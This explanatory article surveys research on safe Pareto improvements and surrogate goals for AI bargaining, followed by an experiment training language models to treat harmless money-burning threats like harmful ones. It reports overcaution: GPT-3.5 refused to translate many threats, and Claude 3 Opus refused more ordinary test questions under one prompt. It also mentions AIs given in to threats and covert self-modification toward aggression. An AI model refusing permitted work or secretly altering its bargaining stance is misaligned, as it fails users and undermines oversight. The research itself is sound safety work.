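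In the Demand Game both countries change their delegates' goals, whereas relocation changes only the target's. An SPI is sometimes possible even when only one side makes a change. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in the journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two robots that choose between two projects and share a resource. Robot 1 is tempted to steal the resource, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can forbid theft and tell the robot to compare the projects as it would have before the ban. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. Both owners end up better off whichever projects the robots would have chosen, and Robot 2's owner changes nothing.

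### Token games

An altered delegate is useful only if the other side can verify its new goals. That may be possible with software, but not when people make the decisions themselves. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore have the principals play a token game. The players first agree which real actions, or lottery over real actions, each pair of choices will lead to. They then write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them simultaneously. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the players kept the agreement.

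In one example from the papers, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated because it provokes international outrage when the other country claims only part. The countries can still agree to use this option, with one sending its navy and the other only announcing its claim. The first country then gets 8 and the second gets −1, and their total of 7 is higher than any they can reach by claiming only part.

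| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the two games are isomorphic. If both countries write "navy", this rule gives −4 (the article prints −5.5), which is the payoff from an even chance of war and of peaceful joint control. The token game therefore halves the chance of war in this case.

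Token games can't reproduce the SPI in the Demand Game. An SPI must leave the payoffs of any efficient outcome unchanged, where an outcome is efficient if no available alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the Demand Game, a win for Aliceland (2, 0) and a win for Bobbesia (0, 2) are both efficient, so each country's payoffs of 0 and 2 can't change. A straight-line rule that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so war must be as bad for each country as before. Giving the delegates their own payoffs avoids this, because how bad conflict is for them no longer has to match how bad it is for the countries.

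*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players destroy some of their own utility or pay each other. By its theorems, neither helps in the Demand Game. Selling a bet to an outsider does help. When the paper's scheme is applied to the Demand Game, the countries sell a security that pays 12 if both write "demand". If both do, they keep the peace, which is worth 1 to each, and each pays the holder 6. Each country ends up with −5, as it would have after a war, but there is no war. A buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that both will write "demand" would pay up to 1.2 for the security, so each country gains up to 0.6 whatever happens.

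The scheme doesn't require anyone to change their values, because the players really do lose 6 each. However, they must be able to pay as much as they would have lost in the conflict. An AI that controls assets worth 100 can't use the scheme to replace a catastrophe worth −10,000. The buyer must also have no influence over how the players bargain.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than plain token games or delegates with new utility functions. However, games with random payoffs don't represent extortion well, and the Demand Game shows that results depend heavily on the structure of the conflict.

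### Better than the default, but perhaps not the best option

Oesterheld pointed out a gap in the argument for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates the point in his agenda. Under the original theorem, an SPI is better than telling the delegates to play the true game as well as they can, but it may not be better than every other instruction.

Aliceland could, for example, order its representative to demand the desert with an army no matter what. If Bobbesia learns of this in time and yields, Aliceland gets 2, whereas under the SPI it might have got only 1 or 0. Aliceland may therefore reject the SPI even though it prefers the SPI to ordinary delegation.

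One of Oesterheld's replies is the ordering described earlier, in which the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other commitment. DiGiovanni suggests looking for a change that improves on every strategy an agent might otherwise use, including a commitment never to yield. Aliceland could then keep its aggressive strategy and add that change.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) construct such a change in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Their players submit programs that can read each other before acting. Unlike the principals in the Demand Game, these players assign probabilities to what the other side will do. Each player chooses the program that is best according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

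In their example, two people's AI assistants need to agree on one of three meeting times. The payoffs are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2 and (1, 1) for slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This can happen if each person expects the other to give way and so submits a program that always chooses their own favourite slot.

A renegotiation program adds a fallback to whatever program the player would otherwise have used, which is called the default program. It works as follows:

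1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If the other program can, it works out what would happen if both default programs ran.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise they act on their defaults.

For instance, both people could keep insisting on their favourite slots but agree to use slot 3 if they clash. This fallback changes the payoffs from a clash from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and does not affect any successful agreement.

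DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding a fallback never lowers a player's expected payoff if each player is certain that the other won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Not punishing means that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program responds just as it would have to the default program alone. The prediction that players will add a fallback also assumes that they prefer having one when they expect it to make no difference.

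### Agreeing on which improvement to use

The players still need to propose the same fallback. In the meeting example, both people prefer any of slots 1, 2 and 3 to no meeting, but each person prefers a different slot. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the disagreement that the SPI was supposed to make harmless.

The parties often at least have less to lose. If Aliceland and Bobbesia replaced war with any of the peaceful results in the Demand Game, each country would get at least 0 instead of the −5 from war. But a country might still refuse every replacement except its favourite.

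DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution in which each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient fallback from the overlap. The players needn't dispute which rule to use, because they can adjust their sets to reach the same results under any such rule.

This guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2, and any lottery between them, so each person's lowest efficient payoff is 1. Suppose the programs would otherwise clash and leave both people with 0. Person 1 can safely add every fallback that gives person 2 exactly 1 and person 1 anything from 1 to 3. Person 2 can do the same with the roles reversed. Both sets now contain (1, 1), so they overlap.

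Adding these fallbacks is safe because they give person 2 no more than she would get by accepting slot 1, person 1's favourite, so she has no reason to bargain harder to obtain one. Person 1 also makes the offer depend on person 2's program, so that it doesn't displace a better agreement they would have reached anyway.

A more generous offer would be risky. Suppose person 1 also accepts an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each of them. If person 2 had been willing to accept slot 1, she now has a reason to withdraw that offer and hold out for the lottery, which would give her 1 more and person 1 1 less. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Whenever the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs make it rational for both to choose programs that don't improve on this minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

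The guarantee can be valuable against extreme threats. In the earlier example of a catastrophe worth −10,000 and an AI that controls only 100, the worst efficient outcome for the AI is handing over everything, and for the threatener it is receiving nothing. They could agree that if a threat fails, the AI will destroy its assets and the threatener will do nothing. If one threat in ten fails and the AI hands over everything in the other nine cases, the expected human loss per threat falls from 1,090 to 100. With relocation, it falls to 90.

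However, the guarantee doesn't help a player for whom full surrender is as bad as conflict. In the Demand Game, an armed country that invades an unarmed one gets 5, more than it can get any other way, so the invasion is efficient. The victim's guaranteed minimum is therefore its payoff from being invaded, −5, which is the same as its payoff from war.

The theorem also assumes that each player is certain the other will respond to its additional fallbacks only by adding some of the same ones. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published algorithm makes this assumption harder to defend. It offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same type of program, so an opponent can renegotiate more aggressively at little risk. Offering the fallback only to opponents that don't do this seems to solve the problem, but he hasn't confirmed this formally. The published version also has everyone submit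 programs simultaneously, and he wants to extend the result to agents that commit at different times.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also used random games to compare how hard the selection problem is under different methods. Changing the delegates' utility functions tended to leave the players with less to disagree about than token games did. Within each method, payments made agreement harder because they let players redistribute gains as well as create them. The method that produces the most SPIs may therefore also make it hardest to agree on which one to use.

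### Mock conflict or a different worst outcome

If two parties would otherwise fight over territory, renegotiation could let their programs hold a lottery instead, with each side as likely to win the territory as it would be in a war. DiGiovanni suggests simulating the war and honouring the result, and names single combat as a historical precedent. The loser still gives up the territory, but the parties avoid the destruction of a real war.

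This requires both sides to take part. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both have renegotiation programs, they keep their demands but agree that if the talks fail, each may attempt a takeover but neither will use such a device. If only one has a renegotiation program, the device is still a danger.

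Relocation requires only the target to change anything, and the threatener picks whichever threat serves him better. This makes it more suitable against a criminal or a government that can't or won't submit a readable program.

A mock conflict, on the other hand, leaves the AI's values unchanged, so there is no artificial fear to delete or replace. But to tell whether the other side is bargaining harder because a fallback exists, each side has to verify how the other's program would have behaved in situations that never arise. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether surrogate goals avoid this problem. If an AI with a surrogate goal makes all the bargaining decisions, the other side might need to verify only that the AI has that goal.

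## Counter-models: when safer conflict changes who threatens and who resists

The theorems compare a harsh conflict with a milder one, assuming that everyone bargains the same way in both. The game theorist Vojta Kovarik tells a story in which that assumption holds. Two principals have already sent out their delegates and can no longer influence them. A fairy nobody has heard of then appears and offers a contract that will replace some of the worst outcomes with better ones. Both principals should sign, since neither they nor their delegates could have planned for her. In reality, people will know about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) beforehand, so they may choose different delegates or give them different orders.

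### The caravan and the bandits

In Kovarik's main example, a merchant sends a caravan with goods worth 10 along a route where bandits live. Each side spends 1 on food, but bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage for free. If the bandits attack with real weapons and the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the other 8 evenly, which leaves each with 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides. The table gives the caravan's payoff first.

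| | Bandits attack with real weapons | Bandits leave the caravan alone |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

This game has an equilibrium in which the bandits attack and the caravan gives in. It also has equilibria in which the bandits stay away because the caravan is at least 60% likely to resist. Kovarik assumes that the bandits normally attack, since otherwise they would have little reason to be bandits.

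Suppose the bandits can attack with harmless weapons instead, and the caravan promises to respond to these as it would to real ones. If the caravan gives in, nothing is ruined, so each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits lose the cost of their food and get −1. Both sides therefore do better with harmless weapons whether the caravan gives in or resists, which makes the switch an SPI.

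The merchant decides before the caravan leaves whether it will give in or resist. Suppose the bandits' leader always attacks but can choose the weapons.

| Merchant's order | Real weapons | Harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The leader does better with harmless weapons whatever the merchant has ordered, getting 4 instead of 3 if the merchant gives in and −1 instead of −2 if he resists. The merchant can predict this, so he orders resistance, which gets him 9 against harmless weapons, while giving in gets him only 4. The only equilibrium is therefore (9, −1). The bandits got 3 before harmless weapons were an option, but now they have no leverage and get −1.

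This result, which might please a designer who wants to protect an AI from threats, depends on the leader choosing her weapons without being able to influence the merchant's order. If she can commit first and let him see it, she will choose real weapons, because he then gives in and she gets 3 instead of −1. Both sides miss the 4 they would get if the merchant could commit first to giving in.

### When either side can leave

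Kovarik next lets both sides stay out of the game. A merchant who stays home gets 0, and a leader who disbands her group and takes up farming gets 1.

| Merchant's order | Real weapons | Harmless weapons | Leader farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 |
| Stay at home | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

When only real weapons are available, the leader could get 3 from banditry, which is more than from farming. Once harmless weapons exist, the leader farms in every equilibrium, because the merchant is too likely to order resistance. This benefits the merchant, who gets 9.

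The result is much worse if the side making threats also does something useful. Kovarik replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and use the same threats to get paid. If the rangers leave, a merchant who takes the road gets −1 instead of 9. He would still refuse to pay rangers who carry harmless weapons, so they take up farming and he stays at home. The payoffs are then (0, 1), although both sides could get 3 when the rangers had only real weapons.

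An SPI could therefore undermine threats that most people want to keep. Kovarik gives taxes and the police as examples, and asks whether SPIs can make bad threats less harmful without disrupting useful ones.

### Many merchants and repeated encounters

This shift can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose many caravans and bands of bandits meet at random, and strategies that earn more become more common. If a share s of the bands use harmless weapons, a caravan that gives in earns 3 + s on average and one that resists earns 11s − 2. Bands with harmless weapons always earn 1 more than bands with real ones, so harmless weapons spread. Once more than half the bands use them, resisting earns more than giving in, so resistance spreads too, and eventually the bandits switch to farming if they can.

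Kovarik thinks this is how things might go if many companies and institutions use AIs that repeatedly deal with each other. An institution that resists the temptation to use more aggressive AIs would lose out to those that don't.

The same two parties can do better if they keep meeting. The leader can use harmless weapons as long as the merchant gives in, and switch permanently to real ones if the merchant ever resists. Resisting once gains the merchant 5, but he then gets 3 instead of 4 in every later encounter, so he loses overall if more than five encounters follow. Both sides can therefore keep getting 4, but only because the bandits still have their real weapons.

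### Who sets the AI's response to threats

Suppose the merchant lets the caravan's crew decide, and the crew dread harmless weapons as much as real ones. They value resisting at −2 and giving in at 3, so they give in, although the merchant would rather they resisted. Relocation creates the same conflict, because the AI dreads the new worst outcome and its designers do not.

In the payoff model's main example, the AI concedes 22.5 to avoid an expected loss of 50. That is reasonable by its own values, even if the threat is harmless to humans. But the designers lose nothing if the AI refuses a harmless threat. They therefore have a reason to give the AI the surrogate goal, so that it attracts harmless threats, and to make it too stubborn to give in to them.

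Suppose some threats are still against people, and any threatener follows through half the time against an AI that always refuses. If f is the share of threats against people, humans lose 50f per threat with this AI and 20.25 + 10f with one that responds as in the original example. Always refusing looks better once roughly half of all threats are harmless. But if threateners notice and all go back to threatening people, without making fewer threats, humans lose 50 per threat, compared with 30.25 if nobody had tried relocation.

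This is one reason for an AI to adopt the surrogate goal before it chooses its bargaining policy. In one example of a partial commitment from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an AI or its developers delegate future bargaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal.

Before the handover, developers still choose the training data and which version of the AI to use, and either choice can make it more stubborn. Kovarik points out that if conflict does less harm, developers may begin to favour more aggressive systems without realizing it. He also worries that a principal could tell an AI to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of the change.

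### Oesterheld's reply

Oesterheld replied that he and Baumann already knew about this problem, but he considers it less of an obstacle than Kovarik does. He agrees there would be a problem if he planned to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and made many decisions differently until then because he was counting on surrogate goals. But an agent that modifies itself immediately makes all its later decisions with the new goal. The problem also has fewer opportunities to arise in an isolated interaction.

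He gives an example with lawyers. Two parties send lawyers to play a game for them and sign a contract that ties each lawyer's fee to the payoffs in the SPI's version of the game, including the artificial ones. The parties may not pay anything extra. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the harmless outcome, and a client may even beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer still has a financial reason to ignore him.

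In the caravan game, the merchant could pay the crew a bonus based on the payoffs for real weapons, whichever weapons the bandits use. The crew would earn a share of 3 for giving in and lose a share of 2 for resisting, so they would give in to harmless weapons too.

The merchant could still look for an unusually stubborn crew. Oesterheld doubts that it is easy to tell how aggressive a lawyer is, but Kovarik suspects people are better at this than they realize. Kovarik expects the problem to be smaller in one-off interactions. Developers could probably judge an AI's aggressiveness more easily than a client could judge a lawyer's, since they can run the AI through thousands of simulated threats before deciding whether to use it.

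### What exactly the caravan promises

The discussion of Kovarik's game also revealed an ambiguity in the promise to treat harmless weapons like real ones. The merchant can keep that promise by resisting both. A stronger promise would be to give the order he would have given if only real weapons existed. He would have ordered the caravan to give in, so both sides would get 4.

Kovarik accepts that the stronger promise avoids his objection, but he doesn't know how anyone could make it. A world where nobody had thought of harmless weapons might have a very different history, and it might not even be clear who the merchant was. He finds such a promise more realistic for a single AI that is far more powerful than its rivals.

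Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a related promise, which they call default-conditional commitment. The players can credibly reveal how they would have played the original game, and can commit to act in a way that depends on it. This helps if a default still exists and someone can inspect it, for instance in the code of an AI that has not yet adopted the SPI, but not much if the developers changed the default years earlier because they expected to use SPIs.

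If bandits can tell which merchants keep the stronger promise, those merchants also have a competitive advantage. Bandits will use harmless weapons against them and real weapons against everyone else, so the trusted merchants get 4 and the others get 3. This reverses the evolutionary result, in which bandits can't tell merchants apart. But a merchant's record only shows what he has done so far, and he may get one very profitable chance to break his promise.

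### Safer conflict can bring more threats and higher demands

Safer conflict can make threateners bolder as well as targets. If merchants give in, harmless weapons raise the bandits' payoff from 3 to 4, so a farmer who earns 3.5 now has a reason to become a bandit. Merchants lose 1 less than before in each existing attack, but they lose 5 in each new one, because they would otherwise have kept 9. They are worse off overall if there is more than one new attack for every five old ones.

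Agents may also demand more because they have less to lose if the other side refuses. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. An agent that expects to use an SPI may start with a higher demand, although the SPI doesn't raise anyone's demands by itself.

Suppose two AIs are dividing resources worth 100. The first can demand 50, which the second will certainly accept, or 60, which it will accept nine times out of ten. If the second AI refuses, they fight. The first AI loses 100 in a real fight, but if both have joined an SPI, they hold a mock fight that leaves both with 0. The table shows the first AI's expected payoffs.

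| | Demand 50 | Demand 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The second AI hasn't joined the SPI | 50 | 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 |
| The second AI has joined the SPI | 50 | 0.9 × 60 = 54 |

If the first AI can see whether the second has joined, it will demand 60 from an AI that has and 50 from one that hasn't. The second AI then gets at most 40 by joining and 50 by staying out, so it stays out.

DiGiovanni's condition of participation independence rules this out. An agent satisfies it if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side participates. The second AI can then join without weakening its bargaining position. In the model that DiGiovanni and colleagues used for their theorem, agents choose their programs independently, so the condition holds for the renegotiation programs described earlier.

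Foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, also concerns what an agent expects. Suppose the first AI can't see whether the second has joined but thinks there is an 80% chance it has. Demanding 60 is then worth 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 44 = 52 on average, so the first AI demands 60 from everyone. This satisfies participation independence, because the demand doesn't depend on what the second AI actually does. But if the first AI is right about the 80%, 2% of encounters now end in a real fight. Without the SPI, it would have demanded 50 and there would have been no fights.

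To satisfy foreknowledge independence, the first AI would have to demand 50, as it would from an AI it knew hadn't joined. It would give up an average gain of 2 and cause no new fights. DiGiovanni likes the condition because it prevents the SPI from backfiring by changing how the AI treats agents that don't use it. But he finds the precise argument for the condition unclear, and he may still revise both definitions.

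A surrogate goal makes the stricter condition easier to satisfy. If the first AI already minds a mock fight as much as a real one, demanding 60 is worth 44 to it in both rows of the table, so it demands 50.

DiGiovanni is looking for concrete cases in which the difference between participation independence and foreknowledge independence matters, and Kovarik's game appears to be one. The merchant gives his order without seeing which weapons the bandits have chosen, so he satisfies participation independence even when he orders resistance. He violates foreknowledge independence, because he would have ordered the caravan to give in if he had known the bandits would use real weapons. Participation independence, the weaker condition, gives the leader a reason to use harmless weapons once the merchant has given his order, but it doesn't stop her from ending up 4 worse off than before such weapons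 existed.

### Reasons to opt out

A 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists higher demands as one of three reasons an agent might expect to do better by opting out of an SPI. The others are the wish to signal aggressiveness and the problem of agreeing on which SPI to use. The post also discusses when each of these obstacles can be overcome.

The caravan game illustrates what signalling might be worth. A leader who insists on real weapons gives up 1 unit of payoff whenever a caravan would have given in anyway, but she gains 5 if her reputation leads a caravan to give in instead of resisting her real weapons. Kovarik expects some agents to refuse SPIs that would benefit them, in the hope that the other side will offer a better one next time.

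An agent may also worry about how outsiders will treat it. DiGiovanni argues that an agent has little reason to bargain harder against SPI users if doing so disqualifies it from the milder outcome. This may not be enough to deter harder bargaining if agents rely on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs. An agent that has opted out loses nothing by being disqualified, and it might demand more if it takes the use of SPIs as a sign that the other side fears conflict.

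Kovarik's main result depends on the common assumption that bargainers play an equilibrium, which another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 posts criticizes. The assumption is plausible only if each side can anticipate what the other will do, and AIs may have good reasons to avoid finding out. Suppose Bob can read Alice's program before choosing his own. Alice may write her program to demand more if he reads it, because reading it suggests that he is willing to adapt. Bob might therefore prefer to commit without reading it, even though this makes a clash more likely.

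If so, the merchant's beliefs matter more than the equilibrium. He will order the caravan to resist if he thinks the bandits are more than 50% likely to use harmless weapons, and to give in otherwise. If he wrongly expects harmless weapons, both sides get −2. Kovarik's game therefore shows that knowledge of an SPI can change how people respond to threats, and can even cause the conflict that the SPI was supposed to make harmless. It doesn't prove that leverage will disappear.

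The Center plans to do more work on SPIs in 2027, although it expects to keep consulting experts and may change its priorities. DiGiovanni's earlier agenda proposed defining the two independence conditions more precisely and working out which bargaining decisions developers need to leave to an AI with a surrogate goal.

### Duels, single combat and counting coup

If SPIs work, we might expect people to have used something like them already. Besides single combat, DiGiovanni names counting coup as a precedent, while noting important differences. In counting coup, Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away. Duellists sometimes agreed to stop at first blood instead of fighting to the death. Kovarik wonders whether a shouting match that never turns into a fistfight also counts.

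These customs show that people can limit the damage from a conflict without ending it, but not that leverage stays the same. Counting coup brought a warrior prestige, but it didn't oblige the enemy to hand anything over. People who shout instead of hitting each other may be afraid of the police or of losing their friends, so they may have no private arrangement to limit harm.

Single combat is closer to an SPI, because the winner's side is supposed to get what it would have got by winning a battle. But this works only if the losers honour the result. In the biblical story of David and Goliath, Goliath promises that the Philistines will serve the Israelites if he loses, but they run away when David kills him. AIs might be able to prevent this by committing in advance through programs that others can inspect.

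Kovarik guesses, with roughly 75% confidence, that SPIs will turn out to be a reformulation of methods people already use, with similar benefits and limitations. He found no clear examples in law or politics, but admits that he knows little about either. The law partly explains the lack of examples in business. Two companies could both gain by replacing a price war with a mock one, but their customers would lose the low prices, and in most countries the deal would violate antitrust law. An agreement to stop running hostile adverts about each other might be easier to defend.

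## Experiments: giving language models a harmless thing to protect

Work on surrogate goals was theoretical until Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build one into language models, in what they believe is the first experiment of its kind. They wanted a model to respond to "I will burn $100" the same way it would to "I will spend $100 harming you". If it gives in to a quarter of the threats of harm, it should also give in to a quarter of the threats to burn money, even though the user loses nothing if the threatener burns the money.

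### Three versions of every threat

The experiment uses 101 scenarios, each a short story with one demand and three alternative threats. In one story, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its online directory. In the default version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about his business if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Every scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. If a model gives in to the pointless threats as well, it is giving in to anything phrased as a threat and hasn't acquired a particular new goal.

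OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the scenarios from a dozen examples and a list of topics that included shoplifting, trade wars and genocide. People then reviewed every scenario twice and corrected most of them. In one of the dozen examples, an airline wants Miami's airport to cut its landing fees by $30,000 and threatens to cancel a route, which would cost the airport $6.5 million and the airline $100,000. Under the payoff model, the airport should cut the fees if it thinks there is even a 0.5% chance that the airline will follow through.

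### Models that refused everything or nothing

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to a threat. Such a model already treats all threats alike, so adding a surrogate goal would be trivial and the test would be uninformative. Other models gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as frequently as to default threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues suspect the second habit comes from the text that models learn from. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves if he isn't paid, he probably has reason to think the other character dreads salty bread. A model that has learned to continue such stories will tend to pay. In effect, it has an unintended surrogate goal for every harmless act. Carrying out these threats would do little damage, but they could be so easy to make that threateners would make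 a great many.

To get more varied behaviour, the researchers gave every model long instructions on how to respond to threats. The models were to act rationally, serve only the user, ignore threats that were silly, empty or too small to matter, and give in to threats that were severe and credible enough. The leverage in the experiment therefore comes partly from these instructions. A user could just as easily tell the model to refuse every harmless threat, and the same temptation led Kovarik's merchant to order resistance.

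### Measuring whether two responses match

A model's answers vary, so the researchers put each threat to it 20 times and counted how often it gave in. For each scenario they compared two rates: how often the original model gives in to the default threat (p₀), and how often the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat (pₛ). Their main measure is the average over all scenarios of

(pₛ − p₀)².

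A value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points if the gap is the same everywhere.

With only 20 answers per threat, chance matters a lot. Suppose a model gives in exactly half the time to both threats. The observed rates will usually differ anyway, and their squared difference will average 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 points. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the amount that chance would add on average:

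(x − y)² − sₓ²/n − sᵧ²/n.

Here x and y are the observed rates, sₓ² and sᵧ² are the sample variances of the two sets of answers, and n is 20. If a model gives in to 12 of 20 default threats and 9 of 20 surrogate threats, the squared difference is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0257, so the estimate is about −0.003. A true squared difference can't be negative, but a negative estimate means the observed gap is no bigger than chance would typically produce. The estimate from a single scenario is therefore imprecise, but the average over 101 scenarios is much more precise.

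The measure doesn't show the direction of a gap, which matters to a threatener. In the payoff model's main example, the AI gives in to nine threats in ten, and a default threat earns the threatener 19.25 on average. If the surrogate threat works 3 percentage points less often, it earns him only about 18.3, so he will keep threatening people. If it works 3 points more often, it earns him about 20.2, and the surrogate goal has increased his leverage. The average can also hide large gaps, since it would be only 0.001 if nine scenarios in ten matched perfectly and the rest were off by 10 points.

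### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest of the four methods adds a prompt that explains surrogate goals. It tells the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of their own money the same as someone spending $1,000 to harm the user. About twenty short examples help the model recognise when this applies. In one, Alice could sue the user over a copyright but threatens to burn $20,000 instead, and the model should respond as if she had threatened to spend $20,000 on suing.

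The prompt contains no examples of correct final decisions. A model that gives in to a particular default threat a quarter of the time should give in to the matching surrogate threat just as often, and no single answer can show that. The right rate also differs from model to model.

The added prompt also conflicts with the model's other instructions, which tell it to ignore any threat that wouldn't harm the user. The added prompt includes a statement that it takes priority, but the model still has to reconcile the two.

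The second method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to give each surrogate threat the same answer it had given to the matching default threat. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing. They also trained the model to keep its usual answers to default threats and to reject pointless threats.

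The training answers never mentioned surrogate goals, so the model learned to respond to a threat to burn money with reasoning about rumours or cancelled flights. This worked surprisingly well, although the mismatch might have confused the model. Training it on decisions without any reasoning worked poorly.

Other versions used answers from GPT-4, a more capable model that gives in at different rates. The researchers discarded some of GPT-4's answers so that the proportions matched GPT-3.5's. Even so, GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from GPT-4's.

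### Detecting, translating and responding

The third method splits the work into three separate requests to a model, and ordinary code passes the text from one to the next.

1. **Detection.** The model checks whether somebody is making a coercive threat to burn money, and whether the money is the threatener's own. A threat to burn the user's money would be an ordinary harmful threat.
2. **Translation.** If the model has detected a surrogate threat, it rewrites the story so that the threatener would spend the same amount on a more natural threat. It leaves everything else alone.
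3. **Response.** The model reads the rewritten story and decides whether to give in. If it detected no surrogate threat, it reads the original story instead.

In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. After translation, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000. The fourth method is the same except that a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 pairs of threats does the translating.

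Each request starts with a blank context, so the prompt for the last step doesn't mention the threat to burn money. If the model instead worked through all three steps in a single chain of reasoning, it might take into account that the user has nothing to lose and become less likely to give in. The explanation of surrogate goals could also make it answer like a game theory textbook, because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. Separate contexts remove both influences. If detection and translation are perfect, the model gives in to both kinds of threat at the same rate, because it is answering the same question.

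The three-step system aims for DiGiovanni's concession equivalence without giving the model a new goal, so it doesn't create an artificial fear that the model might want to delete. The system also resembles Baumann's dormant goal because it changes nothing unless it detects a threat. But whoever runs the code could secretly remove the detection step, so the threatener still needs a reason to trust that the system is intact.

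Mistakes in the first two steps affect leverage. Suppose the system fails to detect one surrogate threat in twenty, and the language model ignores the undetected threats because they wouldn't harm the user. In the payoff model, this deters a threatener as much as a 5% suspicion that the surrogate goal is fake would.

A subtler problem with translation is that the model may not know which harmful act to substitute for the burning money. The stories about David and the publisher both mention the act and its price, but a real threatener may say only that he will burn a million dollars. The model then has to guess what he would otherwise have done with the money, and the more harmful the act it guesses, the more he can extract.

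### How closely the responses matched

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to surrogate threats and responses to default threats. The three-step method was a close second, with or without the fine-tuned translator, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was consistent across the models, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also caused no detectable change in the models' responses to default threats (the estimates of the squared difference were negative), whereas the simple prompt did change them. Keeping these responses unchanged matters when a threatener hasn't heard of the surrogate goal.

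| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Responses to default threats | Responses to pointless threats | Change when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | Changed | Depended on the model | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | No detectable change | Generally good | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | No detectable change | Good | 1–5 points |

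For pointless threats, a good result means that the method didn't make the model more likely to give in. Such a result rules out the possibility that the better methods worked by making the models give in to threats in general.

GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so with that model the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues treat these results with caution. The refusals would also be a serious failure in practice, because a threatener who got no usable response to almost half of his harmless threats would probably go back to harmful ones.

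### Side effects

To test whether the models would also protect money when nobody was making a threat, the researchers created 1,216 more scenarios in which banknotes might burn for other reasons. In 950 of them the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. A model with a surrogate goal shouldn't begin to oppose artists who burn banknotes, for example. Some scenarios use the word "threat" to mean a danger, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

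The researchers measured how much each method changed a model's probability of choosing the action that would save the money. The three-step method changed it by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points when the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 when it couldn't, which the researchers consider unacceptable in most circumstances.

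Fine-tuned models changed by about 9 points, but they also received the simple prompt in this test, so the training may not have caused the whole change. The researchers had asked for stories in which neither action was obviously right. A small influence can change such decisions, so the effects would probably be smaller in everyday work.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did as well with the prompt as without it.

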